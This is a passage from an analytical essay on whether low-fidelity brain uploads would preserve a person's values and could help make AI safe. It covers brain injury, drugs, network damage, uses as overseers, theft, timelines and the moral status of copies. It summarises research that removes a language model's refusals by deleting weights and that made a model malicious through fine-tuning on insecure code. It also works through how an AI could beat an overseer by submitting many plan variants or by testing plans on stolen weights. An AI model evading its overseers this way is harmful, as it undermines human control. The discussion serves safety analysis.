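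Questions about reasons are better at revealing a change in values. The 2018 review reports that people with ventromedial damage judge an act mostly by its outcome and give too little weight to what the person intended. Capitani and colleagues describe the same pattern in frontotemporal dementia. In one study, 21 patients were more lenient than healthy people towards someone who tried to harm another and failed, and harsher towards someone who caused harm by accident. A copy with this fault would agree with the person it was copied from about most crimes, because the offender usually both intends harm and causes it.

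Frontotemporal dementia can also affect judgment in the easy cases. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* found that patients were more willing than healthy people to approve of acts that nearly everyone rejects. How often patients approved was related to how much grey matter they had in the ventromedial region.

The age at injury also matters. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that ventromedial injuries before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists every attempt to correct it. People injured as adults still know the rules they learned earlier. If the region is needed more for acquiring moral knowledge than for storing it, a copy with a fault there might seem acceptable until it could learn, and then get worse.

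These dilemmas are all hypothetical, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that nobody knows what the patients would do in a real emergency. It also notes that when people with ventromedial damage played a game for real money, they were more likely than others to reject an unfair offer, even though rejecting it left them with nothing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poor control of anger at unfair treatment, which these patients have along with a lack of concern about harming others. So the injury does not simply make people calmer or more calculating.

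### Drugs that leave the wiring alone

Drugs can change moral behaviour within hours, without changing which neurons connect to which. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease, many of whom took dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Of those taking dopamine agonists, 17.1 percent had a compulsive problem with gambling, shopping, sex or eating, compared with 6.9 percent of the other patients. About 5 percent of the whole sample had a gambling problem.

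A survey can't prove that the drugs were responsible, but doctors often see the compulsions fade when patients reduce the dose. Most people on the drugs had no such problem, so a similar chemical disturbance seriously harmed some people but not others. If one person's copy kept its values despite a slight error in its dopamine system, a modeller could not assume that another person's copy would too.

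Serotonin affects how people weigh harm. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave 30 healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels. The drug made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, in the same kind of emotional dilemma that Koenigs and colleagues used.

In 2015, Crockett's group tested behaviour with real consequences by asking 175 healthy people to trade money against mildly painful electric shocks, for themselves or for a stranger. After a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence to spare themselves a shock and 44 pence to spare the stranger. After citalopram, they gave up about 60 and 73 pence. The drug raised both amounts by roughly the same proportion, so people still cared somewhat more about hurting the stranger than about hurting themselves. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, removed that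 extra concern for the stranger.

The effect on concern for the stranger seems more worrying in a copy than the effect on how bad all pain seems. Someone who finds all pain a bit worse than before still has much the same priorities, but no longer putting a stranger's pain ahead of their own would change those priorities, even if the amounts of money involved are small.

These volunteers had the same connectome before and after taking the pill. A copy could therefore have a perfect wiring diagram and still represent the person as though they were on a drug they had never taken. But nobody would say that a single antidepressant pill turned the volunteers into different people. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard for emulation, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, suggests a reasonable limit. If a copy's choices differ from its subject's by no more than the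 subject's own choices differ between a good week and a bad one, the copy has probably kept the subject's values as well as the subject does, although its error would last, unlike the effect of the pill.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Drugs can do so much because they affect a vast number of synapses in the same way. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose someone's reluctance to hurt people depends on the total input from a million synapses of similar strength. A poor scan gets each one wrong by about 50 percent, at random, so some come out too strong and others too weak. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically wrong by only

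50% ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05%.

Small errors that all go in the same direction can change a copy's values more than large random ones. Suppose one scan gets the strength of each synapse wrong by 50 percent at random. The errors mostly cancel, so the total input behind the copy's reluctance to hurt people is off by only 0.05 percent. A second scan gets each synapse wrong by only 5 percent, but always in the same direction, perhaps because the modeller misjudged one kind of receptor. These errors don't cancel, so the total is off by 5 percent, a hundred times as much as in the first copy.

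Whether the error changes a decision depends on how close the decision was. Say the person's reluctance to commit some harmful act has a strength of 100, and that it stays above 97 in the first copy but drops to 95 in the second. If the reasons in favour of the act have a strength of 20, both copies will refuse, as the original would. If those reasons have a strength of 97, the original and the first copy will still refuse, but the second copy will go ahead. The patients with ventromedial damage showed a similar pattern. They refused the outrageous acts like everyone else and differed only on the hard decisions.

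Real brains don't just add up their inputs, and feedback circuits can amplify random errors instead of averaging them out. But if the calculation is roughly right, it gives some reason to expect memories and values to fail differently. The memory of a particular afternoon may depend on relatively few synapses, so random errors have less chance to cancel. A widely used disposition, such as dislike of cruelty, may survive a lot of random error but still change because of one mistaken assumption about a chemical.

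Lo-fi methods make many assumptions that could cause the same error at many synapses. If Dalrymple's rules for working out receptor densities from synapse shapes were slightly wrong for one person, they would be wrong in the same direction at billions of synapses. When Shiu and colleagues reversed a single assumption about glutamate in their fly model, the model went wrong in this way.

The kind and place of an error may therefore matter more than its amount, and a coarse copy might be adequate if it had fine detail in a few systems. Some of these systems are small. In the healthy men whom McCormick and colleagues scanned, the hippocampi and amygdalae together measured about 9 cubic centimetres, or 0.65 percent of the volume that Dalrymple planned to scan. At the rate of his $120 billion microscope plan, scanning them would cost about $800 million. Gwern's plan to scan the most informative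 regions first could benefit from their small size.

An injury can show that a value depends on a region without showing that the region contains it. Removing a fuse silences a radio, but copying only the fuse in detail would not reproduce the sound. Similarly, the ventromedial cortex may mostly pass on emotional signals whose content depends on the rest of the brain. Dopamine and serotonin receptors are also spread throughout much of the brain, so a scan of a few regions would not capture them all. A modeller might do better to measure a few kinds of molecule accurately across the whole brain than everything in a few regions.

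### Damaging networks on purpose

Researchers can do experiments on artificial neural networks that nobody could do on a person, because they know every weight (the number that sets the strength of a connection). Engineers already delete information from language models to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, and pruning removes some weights.

Junyuan Hong and colleagues (2024) compressed several language models and tested them for bias, ethical judgement, resistance to misuse and similar traits. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 did little harm. The models did much worse at 3 bits, and removing half the weights also harmed them. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal all of the damage. The 4-bit result is close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for the strength of a synapse, but this may well be a coincidence,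 since weights and synapses do different jobs.

Damage can also change conduct while mostly sparing ability. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) found that about 3 percent of the weights in Meta's Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusing dangerous requests but not for general usefulness. When the researchers deleted those weights, the models largely stopped refusing but remained nearly as capable. Koenigs's patients, who had normal intelligence but severely reduced guilt, are the obvious human comparison.

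Training can do similar damage without deleting anything. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which it supplied code with security holes and did not warn the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, about a fifth of its answers were malicious or otherwise unacceptable, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model trained on these examples learned to write the same flawed code but did not become malicious on other topics.

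This matters for any copy made by adapting a shared model to one person's recordings. If the recordings showed the subject cutting corners at work, the copy might become dishonest in general, even if the subject was scrupulous at home. The control experiment suggests that recordings that also showed why the subject cut corners might prevent this.

The comparison with brains is loose. Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned almost everything else, so refusals may be unusually easy to remove. Human concern for others develops from early childhood and draws on several brain systems, which could make it sturdier. A model can also refuse simply because it has learned to recognise forbidden topics, without anything resembling concern for the person who might get hurt.

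Wei and colleagues also chose their 3 percent of the weights deliberately, whereas a scanner's errors would not be targeted at moral conduct. Losing a random 3 percent would probably do little. But a scanner that cannot detect a particular molecule misses it everywhere, and if a value relies on that molecule, the effect could resemble a deliberate attack.

### Deleting information and trying to restore it

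Two groups at the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire wanted to use artificial networks to find out how much a scan can miss. According to the Foresight Institute, one group was looking for the simplest thing to upload, and its candidates included worms, rotifers and tardigrades. It planned to remove information systematically from residual networks, which are fairly resilient because their shortcut connections let signals skip layers. The group expected to need six months and about $50,000.

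The other group wanted to reproduce the defects of real imaging methods. An imaging expert would identify what a microscope loses, and a machine-learning engineer would remove the equivalent from a neural network and try to restore its performance. They could then compare the restored network with the undamaged one to see exactly what the restoration got wrong. The group expected this to take from one month to more than six. It was among the cheapest ideas at the workshop, but participants ranked it seventh of eight.

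Neither group seems to have published a result. Others have done parts of the experiment. Lappalainen and colleagues, for example, reconstructed digit-reading networks. Engineers who prune language models routinely recover much of the lost ability by retraining them on plentiful text or on the undamaged model's answers. But a modeller with a preserved brain has no undamaged version to consult, and would have to fill the gaps using what other brains have in common.

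Researchers could test how much error a model's values can survive by training a hundred versions of one language model to have different characters, with some more honest, cautious or forgiving than others. They would add errors to the weights of one version, like those a brain scanner might introduce, and restore it using only the other 99. Then they would compare the restored version with the original on familiar choices, on cases designed to separate one motive from another, and on the positions it reached after long argument. By repeating this with increasingly large errors, they could see whether skills or character failed first.

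The restored model might be fluent and sensible but have roughly the average character of the other 99. That would be a bad sign for anyone hoping to copy a particular person, but it could be good enough for someone who wanted only ordinary human values, provided the average character was coherent.

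## Would lo-fi uploads help make AI safe, and in time?

Some of the work AI safety researchers have in mind might require only a copy with ordinary human values. For other work, the copy would need to do original research for months, or stay decent after gaining enormous power. In either case, the copy would have to be ready before the AI systems it was supposed to help with.

### The case for copying people first

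*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Salamon based on joint work with Carl Shulman, gave an early version of the safety argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Salamon thought that a powerful AI with almost any set of goals would change the world in ways that killed us. Emulated people would at least be familiar and start with human values. She didn't expect them to remain the most advanced minds for long, because emulated researchers could also design AGI, and faster than we could. She hoped they would do it more safely.

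Much of that hope rested on how fast emulations could think. Developers in a race are tempted to skip safety work, but a developer with very fast researchers would have time to be careful. Salamon estimated that the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If the leading AI project had the same lead and its emulations thought a thousand times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safeguards.

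Operators could also save a copy of an upload when it was working well, restart from that copy whenever the upload's attitude changed, and test it repeatedly in a narrow role. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time, and accepted that moral objections might rule these methods out. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes the same conflict between making AI systems safe and treating them well.

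A thousandfold speed-up now looks unlikely for a detailed emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, puts the limit at about five times human speed, because the simulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond and thousands of chips must finish each step before any can begin the next. At that speed, an emulation could do 20 years of thinking during a four-year lead. Each emulation would occupy about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour to run. Even at five times human speed, an hour of its thought would cost $8,000, or 40 times the memo's assumed rate for a senior professional. One percent of the AI chips forecast in the memo for the end of 2027 could run 50 emulations, which would do the work of 250 people.

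A lo-fi copy could be far cheaper, because it doesn't have to simulate individual neurons. The memo cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. At 67 trillion operations a second for each H100, that comes to

10¹⁵ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 15 chips,

or about $30 an hour. The chips that could run 50 detailed emulations could then run more than 60,000 lo-fi copies. Nobody knows whether a copy this small could keep anyone's character, and the memo's author doubts that it would stay faithful over months or years. But cost is a much weaker objection to lo-fi uploading than to hi-fi. The main doubt about a lo-fi copy is whether it would be accurate enough for its job.

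### Four jobs for a copy

Steven Byrnes lists several uses for emulations in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). ("X-risk" is existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad.) Emulations could do alignment research. They could also do the jobs people would otherwise want AGI for, which would make a ban on AGI easier to keep. Developers might also make them more intelligent while keeping their human values. A commenter adds that an AI could study an emulation to learn what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do any work.

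These and similar proposals need different things from a copy:

| Job | What the copy must have | How long it must stay accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Its subject's skills and the ability to learn | Weeks or months |
| Overseer of other AI systems | Sound moral judgement that is hard to manipulate | Minutes |
| Source of judgements for training AI | Typical human answers, for typical human reasons | Minutes |
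| The powerful AI itself | Values that survive great power and constant learning | Indefinitely |

A researcher needs the most ability, and a frozen copy would struggle with anything that takes weeks to learn. But people can check much of a researcher's work, so a small fault in its values might do little harm. AI systems are already taking over this job, however. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, a lo-fi researcher would need some advantage over existing systems, most plausibly that people would trust it more.

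Lo-fi uploads could also help with research in a more modest way. In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), its author suggests running a copy of yourself for only twenty seconds at a time. If the copy could quickly predict that you would soon regret a step in your reasoning, it could warn you before you wasted an afternoon on it. A frozen copy might be enough for this, since it would never have to remember anything.

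A copy that stays accurate for only a few minutes could also oversee other AI systems, by judging whether their plans are acceptable. It could read far more plans than a person could, but an AI might look for plans that fool the copy. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from image recognition, where a change too small for people to notice makes a network confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. On standard sets of small images, the networks that best resist such tricks took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and people still resist them better. A copy trained on recordings would also be an artificial network, so it might have human opinions and still be much easier to fool than a human.

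Suppose the copy wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An AI that submits one harmful plan will almost certainly fail. If it can submit 1,000 different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%,

and with 10,000 versions it is nearly certain to succeed. This assumes that the AI is only guessing. If it could study the copy, it would need fewer attempts. An operator could limit the damage by allowing few attempts and treating a series of rejected plans as a warning.

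Using a copy to train an AI creates a similar problem, because training rewards whatever the copy approves, including its mistakes. Developers already train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, object that this shapes a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals unchanged. Ratings from a copy would not fix that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also questions whether developers need the copy, because language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can question living people. Unlike a living person, though, a copy could answer a million slightly different versions of a question, which would help researchers find out which features of a situation its judgement depends on.

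### A person as the AI itself

The most ambitious proposal is to make the powerful AI itself an imitation of a person. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* starts from its author's confidence that a faster copy of him would not turn against him, because both would want to protect the same family and learn the answers to the same mathematical problems. If he is right, a less intelligent mind can safely rely on a more intelligent one in at least this case.

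He suspects it may be essentially the only case. An AI that serves someone well across many unfamiliar tasks has to keep predicting what that person would want, and he thinks its model of the person would eventually become so detailed that it amounted to an upload. Friendship is an obvious counterexample, since friends look after each other without being copies. He replies that close friends also simulate each other in detail. This reply seems hasty, because parents can care a great deal about a newborn whose mind they can hardly simulate.

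The training would use recordings of the person's brain as well as behaviour, for a reason the earlier proposals didn't discuss. Predicting what someone will do can be harder than doing it. Suppose a woman is asked to name a city, and she says Lisbon. A program that worked like her brain would need to name only one city. But training scores a model on the probability it gave to Lisbon, so the model has to estimate how likely she was to name each city. It could do that by running something like her mind many times, or by being cleverer than she is. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that training might therefore produce a superhuman "actress" that plays the person convincingly, and there is no guarantee that such a network would keep behaving like her in new situations.

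If the model can see a recording of the woman's brain activity from just before she speaks, it needs much less intelligence to guess the word. But then it may only learn to read a decision she has already made. The proposal is to start with recent brain activity and supply older and older data as training goes on. The delay between the recording and the word might grow from half a second to a minute and then to an hour, until the model has to work out the decision itself.

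The author would train the network from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that it could not start out much smarter than its subject. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the shortage of data worse. A compromise would be to train first on brain recordings from many people, as Gwern suggests, and leave out the internet text that gives language models their superhuman knowledge.

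An imitation of a person would probably also be less capable than an AI trained in the ordinary way with the same computing power. The author expects the gap to be more than a constant factor, so doubling or tripling the imitation's computing power would not close it. He would like developers to pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research while imitations worked on alignment at high speed. Without a pause, an imitation would have to make itself much more intelligent while preserving its values, which he thinks would be very hard.

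### Would the research help AI developers more?

Salamon was least certain about whether emulation could come first. Emulation requires powerful computers, brain imaging and knowledge of how neurons compute. Progress in all three would also help someone build an AI that used the brain's methods but lacked its values. She did not know whether this progress would help emulation or that kind of AI more.

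*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that AI developers would benefit from the research first. Its author would welcome a finished emulation but thinks that solving only 5 to 95 percent of the problems would be bad. Some of the brain's abilities are easier to reproduce than a whole human mind, and AI companies are good at finding uses for them. According to the essay, the company Flourish already has half a billion dollars in funding, and one of its neuroscientists hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Keeping the research secret until an emulation was complete might help, but the author thinks such a large project would leak.

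The argument applies directly to lo-fi uploading, whose advocates want to use machine learning to fill in what they cannot measure. The essay warns that this is likely to make a model more capable without making it much more human. Training a network to be useful is easier than training it to be useful in the way a particular person is, so a team that began with a partial copy could end up with a more capable AI that resembles the person less.

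Byrnes agrees with the general worry but thinks connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, is an exception. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he divides the brain into parts that learn and parts that supply innate drives. The cortex is mostly a learning system, and a map of it would mainly show what the animal has learned, which would be little help in building a new learner. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, some of which presumably produce social instincts such as compassion. Understanding these circuits might help developers give an AI similar drives.

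A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the same argument, saying that the drives depend on a few thousand groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe only about ten more each year. At that rate, describing them all would take several centuries. A connectome could help researchers decide which cells to study first, though it would not reveal which ones produce compassion. Marblestone and Payne also want to map these deep structures, which they say existing connectomes leave out.

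The essay accepts that its argument is not mainly about mapping. But it expresses distrust of anyone who claims to be accelerating AI a little in exchange for a lot of safety, because other people have said this with bad results and their funders couldn't tell which projects would do harm. This is a good reason for funders to be cautious, though it doesn't show that Byrnes is wrong about the hypothalamus.

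The danger may be small in any case. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That is an average, so there could still be a small chance of a discovery that speeds AI up much more. But AI has advanced very quickly with little recent help from neuroscience, and a critic of emulation research agrees that AI seems to have taken few ideas from the brain so far.

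Whether lo-fi copies are an exception depends on their job. The commenter who defends mapping is not worried about a low-fidelity emulation that can't figure out anything new. The essay's author replies in effect that such a copy would be of little use, since anything that makes an emulation powerful would also be valuable to AI developers. He is probably right about copies that do research. But an overseer is useful for its judgement, and could still be useful if it were slow, forgetful and bad at mathematics. Developers would learn little from it about making AI more powerful.

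### Human values with too much power

In discussing whether the brain is a safe model for AI, Mineault and colleagues point out that humans start wars, favour people like themselves and are easy to manipulate. They also doubt that choosing an admirable subject, such as Gandhi, would solve the problem. They would rather reproduce particular features of human minds, such as reliable perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leave the rest. This would be hard with a copy trained on one person's recordings, because the training would also reproduce the person's faults.

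Commenters on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* make the objection more sharply. One recalls a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, but fears some sincere believers even more, because they might use great power to force everyone to agree with them or to recreate Hell. Another cites the essay *Morality is Scary* and worries about what people would do with the resources of whole galaxies. Even a perfect copy would not help, because it would preserve the values that worry these commenters.

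The author replies that unaligned AI is a much greater danger. He would copy more than ten people, and he expects the decent majority to restrain the others, as happens now. If each of eleven copies independently had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least six were dangerous would be about 6 in a million. But copies made by the same method would share some of its errors. If the training weakened every copy's concern for strangers, all eleven could be dangerous even though none of the people copied were.

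He would also choose the first subjects for their ability to think about philosophical questions. The commenter who cited *Morality is Scary* answers that such a group would not represent humanity. It would probably contain far more atheists than the general population, for example, and many people would therefore oppose giving it power. Power might also corrupt people who were chosen well.

A lo-fi copy's tendency towards common opinions would offer some protection against monstrous values. But there is little evidence about how an ordinary person would behave with superhuman abilities, and there are no recordings of anyone who has them. This is a serious objection to making a copy the powerful AI itself, but a much weaker one to using it as an overseer that can only answer yes or no and that people can switch off.

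### Stolen and altered copies

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that emulation would be comparatively safe if people could keep control of their own computers, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time was easy to steal. They tentatively favoured open research because they saw some reason to think good computer security was possible.

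A lo-fi copy would be harder to protect than a detailed emulation because it would be smaller. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the state of a detailed emulation would take up 3 to 5 petabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need about a year to download 4 petabytes, and at least 10,000 advanced chips to run the emulation. A lo-fi copy stored as a network of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up 200 gigabytes. The thief could download it in 27 minutes and run it on a handful of chips.

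A lo-fi upload would also be easier to change. Rao's comparison of approaches, compiled after the 2024 workshop, lists as a benefit of lo-fi methods that the resulting minds would be "easily modifiable" with existing machine-learning techniques. A thief could use the same techniques to remove a copy's objections to a task, much as Wei and colleagues removed a language model's refusals. Rao's table lists the abuse of brain data and models as a risk of lo-fi uploading, and the participants who worked on hi-fi methods considered their own approach safer.

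A thief could also use a stolen copy against its subject. A fraudster could try thousands of stories on the copy until one persuaded it to hand over money, then tell that story to the real person. An AI supervised by a copy could do the same if it obtained the copy's weights, testing plans in private and submitting only one that it knew would pass. Operators would therefore have to protect the copy at least as carefully as they protected the AI it supervised.

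Misuse could harm the copies themselves, if they can be harmed. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) raises concerns about how vulnerable conscious emulations would be. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* fears that people would run private servers full of copies and do whatever they liked to them, undetected. The commenter also doubts that governments would defend the copies' rights for long, because copies on a server could not rise up against a government that ignored them, as citizens can. The post's author accepts that society needs a plan, but expects people to put a huge amount of work into one once uploading looks practical.

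### Seven years against the AI schedules

The Berkeley workshop's estimates for a lo-fi human upload ranged from seven to 20 years. Whether uploads would come in time to help with advanced AI also depends on when that AI arrives, and forecasts for that vary even more.

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported much later forecasts for AGI. Among respondents who expected AGI before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a good forecasting record) gave 2047. For detailed emulation, the sceptical memo quotes Max Schons, who suggests the late 2040s for a first human model but says he could be wrong by decades.

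| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Lo-fi human upload, seven years from the workshop | 2031 |
| Lo-fi human upload, seven years from a start in 2027 | 2034 |
| Lo-fi human upload, 20 years from the workshop | 2044 |
| AGI, median superforecaster | 2047 |
| First detailed human emulation, Schons's estimate | Late 2040s |
| AGI, median expert | 2050 |

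The 2031 date depends on funding having started in 2024, and there is no sign that it did. All of Foresight Institute's AI safety grants, at about $5 million a year, would take 200 to 400 years to cover the workshop's cost estimate of $1–2 billion. Even a 2027 start is therefore optimistic. If work did start then and OpenAI meets its target, a lo-fi upload would arrive about six years after the automated researcher.

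On the survey's dates, the same upload would arrive 13 to 16 years before AGI. But under the survey's definition, AI is AGI only if it outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could do most safety research, or a great deal of damage, well before that. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent AI benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So the upload's real lead would probably be shorter than 13 years, and there may be none.

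Advanced AI could speed up uploading. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a detailed emulation would still take at least six months after the arrival of AGI, and more likely over a year, because neurons take months to mature in a laboratory and someone has to prepare and scan real tissue. A method based on recordings would also take time. A thousand volunteers who each wore a recording device for eight hours a day could produce a million hours of data in 125 days. If the devices were implants, surgeons would first have to operate on every volunteer. The recordings would also capture difficult decisions only as fast as volunteers faced them, which AI could not speed up much.

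Work on uploading might help make AI safer before anyone is copied. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that research towards emulation could first produce better brain-computer interfaces, which might help people work with AI. Mineault and colleagues examine eight ways neuroscience could contribute to AI safety. One closely resembles lo-fi uploading because it would train models on brain activity and behaviour and give them simulated bodies. Another is detailed biophysical simulation, the basis of hi-fi uploading, which they think is probably "many years out" for a whole brain. Several others don't require copying anyone, such as using brain data to adapt existing AI systems or trying to work out what the brain's reward signals encourage. The group warns against relying only on these more abstract approaches, because nobody yet knows which biological details make people behave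 safely.

### If AI development slowed down

A long pause in AI development would improve the prospects for lo-fi uploading more than any likely advance in neuroscience. The author of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* thinks emulations could matter only during a global moratorium, and has estimated what early research would then be worth. Suppose the moratorium has the same small chance, h, of collapsing each month. If emulations would take T months to build and early research saves Δ months, that research makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses in the months it saved. The chance of this is about

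hΔ × e^(−hT)

and is highest when h is 1/T. The memo takes T as 12 months and expects an early investment of $100 million to save just 0.3 months, or about nine days. The highest possible value is then

0.3 ÷ (12 × 2.718) ≈ 0.9%,

and the author settles on 0.3 percent as more realistic. He puts the chance that emulations would be useful at 10 percent, the chance of a moratorium in that case at 10 percent, and the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrived in time at 10 percentage points. Multiplying all four gives a reduction of 3 in a million for the $100 million.

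Most of this pessimism comes from the nine days. The author assumes that advanced AI would soon redo almost everything researchers had achieved without it. That is less plausible for recordings of people's lives, which take time to collect and do not become worthless when better AI arrives. Suppose a pause lasts four years on average, and a lo-fi copy would take five years from its start, or three if researchers had already collected the recordings. The chance that the pause would last long enough for the faster project but not for the slower one is

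e^(−3/4) − e^(−5/4) ≈ 19%.

With the memo's other assumptions unchanged, early work would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. The work would cost more than $100 million, and nobody knows whether it would save two years. But the calculation shows that the value of starting early depends heavily on whether the work would still be useful once advanced AI existed.

If governments paused AI by banning the training of large neural networks, they would also ban most recording-trained uploads, which are large neural networks. Governments could make an exception for uploads, but AI developers would then have a reason to describe ordinary AI systems as copies of people. The commenter who defends brain mapping in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that almost everyone he can think of who is working on the most dangerous new kinds of AI already presents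 that work as good for safety. To enforce the exception, inspectors would need a way to tell a genuine copy from an AI trained to resemble one.

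## What would be owed to an imperfect copy?

An inspector who could tell whether an upload is a genuine copy or a good imitation would also help settle how people should treat it. If a copy can suffer, or wants things for itself, then confining, editing or deleting it might wrong it. Philosophers say a being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake.

At the 2023 Oxfordshire workshop, the philosopher Robert Long contrasted AI alignment with AI welfare, the effort to make AI go well for the AI systems themselves. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he presented emulation as an easy case for AI welfare because emulations are similar enough to humans for people to consider them conscious.

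Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) give a more general argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Some possible AI systems would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration. An accurate emulation fits this argument well. A lo-fi copy leaves out details on purpose, so its status depends on whether the omitted details are relevant.

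### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that an accurate emulation would be conscious. He imagines engineers replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons would, until no biological neurons are left. Because each part does what the old neuron did, the person acts and talks as before and never reports a change.

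The person's consciousness might vanish at one particular step. If that step replaced a large piece of the brain, the engineers could redo it in smaller and smaller steps. Either consciousness would then fade gradually, or replacing a single neuron or an even smaller part would take the person from full consciousness to none. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely.

Consciousness might instead fade. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white, yet still describe a red sunset and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone who otherwise functions normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout, and that it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness,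 just as a simulated computer really is a computer, whereas a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

The argument assumes the parts are perfect. If the engineers used parts with the errors of a coarse scan, the person's behaviour would start to change. The person might complain that colours looked dull, and the complaint might be accurate. Fading seemed implausible only because the person would have to be unaware of it, so the argument can't rule out faded consciousness in a coarse copy. It also doesn't show that consciousness would fade, since people with brain injuries often behave differently after the injury but are still conscious.

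A model trained on recordings may have no part that corresponds to any neuron. Engineers could perhaps install Gwern's modules one brain region at a time, but a single large network would have to replace the whole brain in one step, so there would be no partly replaced brains to reason about. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might use brain images, videos and writings to reconstruct something close to a person's functional organisation. Matching the person's behaviour would not be enough for that, because many differently wired brains could have produced the same behaviour.

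Asking the copy whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question. A network trained to talk like its subject will say yes because the subject would have, whether or not it feels anything.

### Organisation, biology or behaviour

Functionalists think a mind depends on its organisation, but they still have to say how fine-grained that organisation must be. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* suggests it may not matter whether memories are stored in neural connections or on a disk, provided the rest of the mind can retrieve the same contents quickly enough.

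Two leading theories of consciousness also leave out most biological detail. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning, speech and movement. Higher-order thought theory holds that a feeling or perception becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it. A lo-fi copy might meet either condition without having the right neurons, but so might an AI that isn't a copy of anyone. Bradley and Saad argue that an AI with a global workspace, senses and the ability to learn while running would deserve moral consideration in its own right. A model trained on recordings could therefore deserve moral consideration even if it failed as a copy.

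Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, agrees that both theories are favourable to emulation, but doubts that a brain's wiring is enough to reproduce a mind. Neuromodulators can silence a whole circuit or change how a neuron fires, and in *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. He thinks functionalists must therefore either look for the mind's organisation below the level of neurons, perhaps far below, or give up functionalism about consciousness and accept a biological theory. The first option would mean that a copy needs much more detail.

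The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory that consciousness depends on the brain's own electrical and chemical machinery. If he is right, an upload on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, however accurate it was. One of his arguments relies on an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can name only three or four letters in total. But if the experimenter picks a row after they have seen the letters, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is, so they seem to have seen all twelve.

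Block infers that people experience more than they can report, which is a problem for global workspace theory. But even if he is right, it doesn't follow that only living tissue can be conscious. Chalmers points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so our ignorance about computers is no reason to favour neurons. Mandelbaum himself says only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

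He also warns that an upload without feelings might have no desires, and so might do nothing on its own initiative. A model trained to reproduce its subject's choices would at least act as if it had desires, so the warning matters more for whether such a model has moral status than for whether it would be useful.

On a third view, anything that reliably acts like a person has moral status. This has some appeal, since behaviour is most of the evidence people have about one another's minds. But it would give the same status to a network that had only learned to imitate a person.

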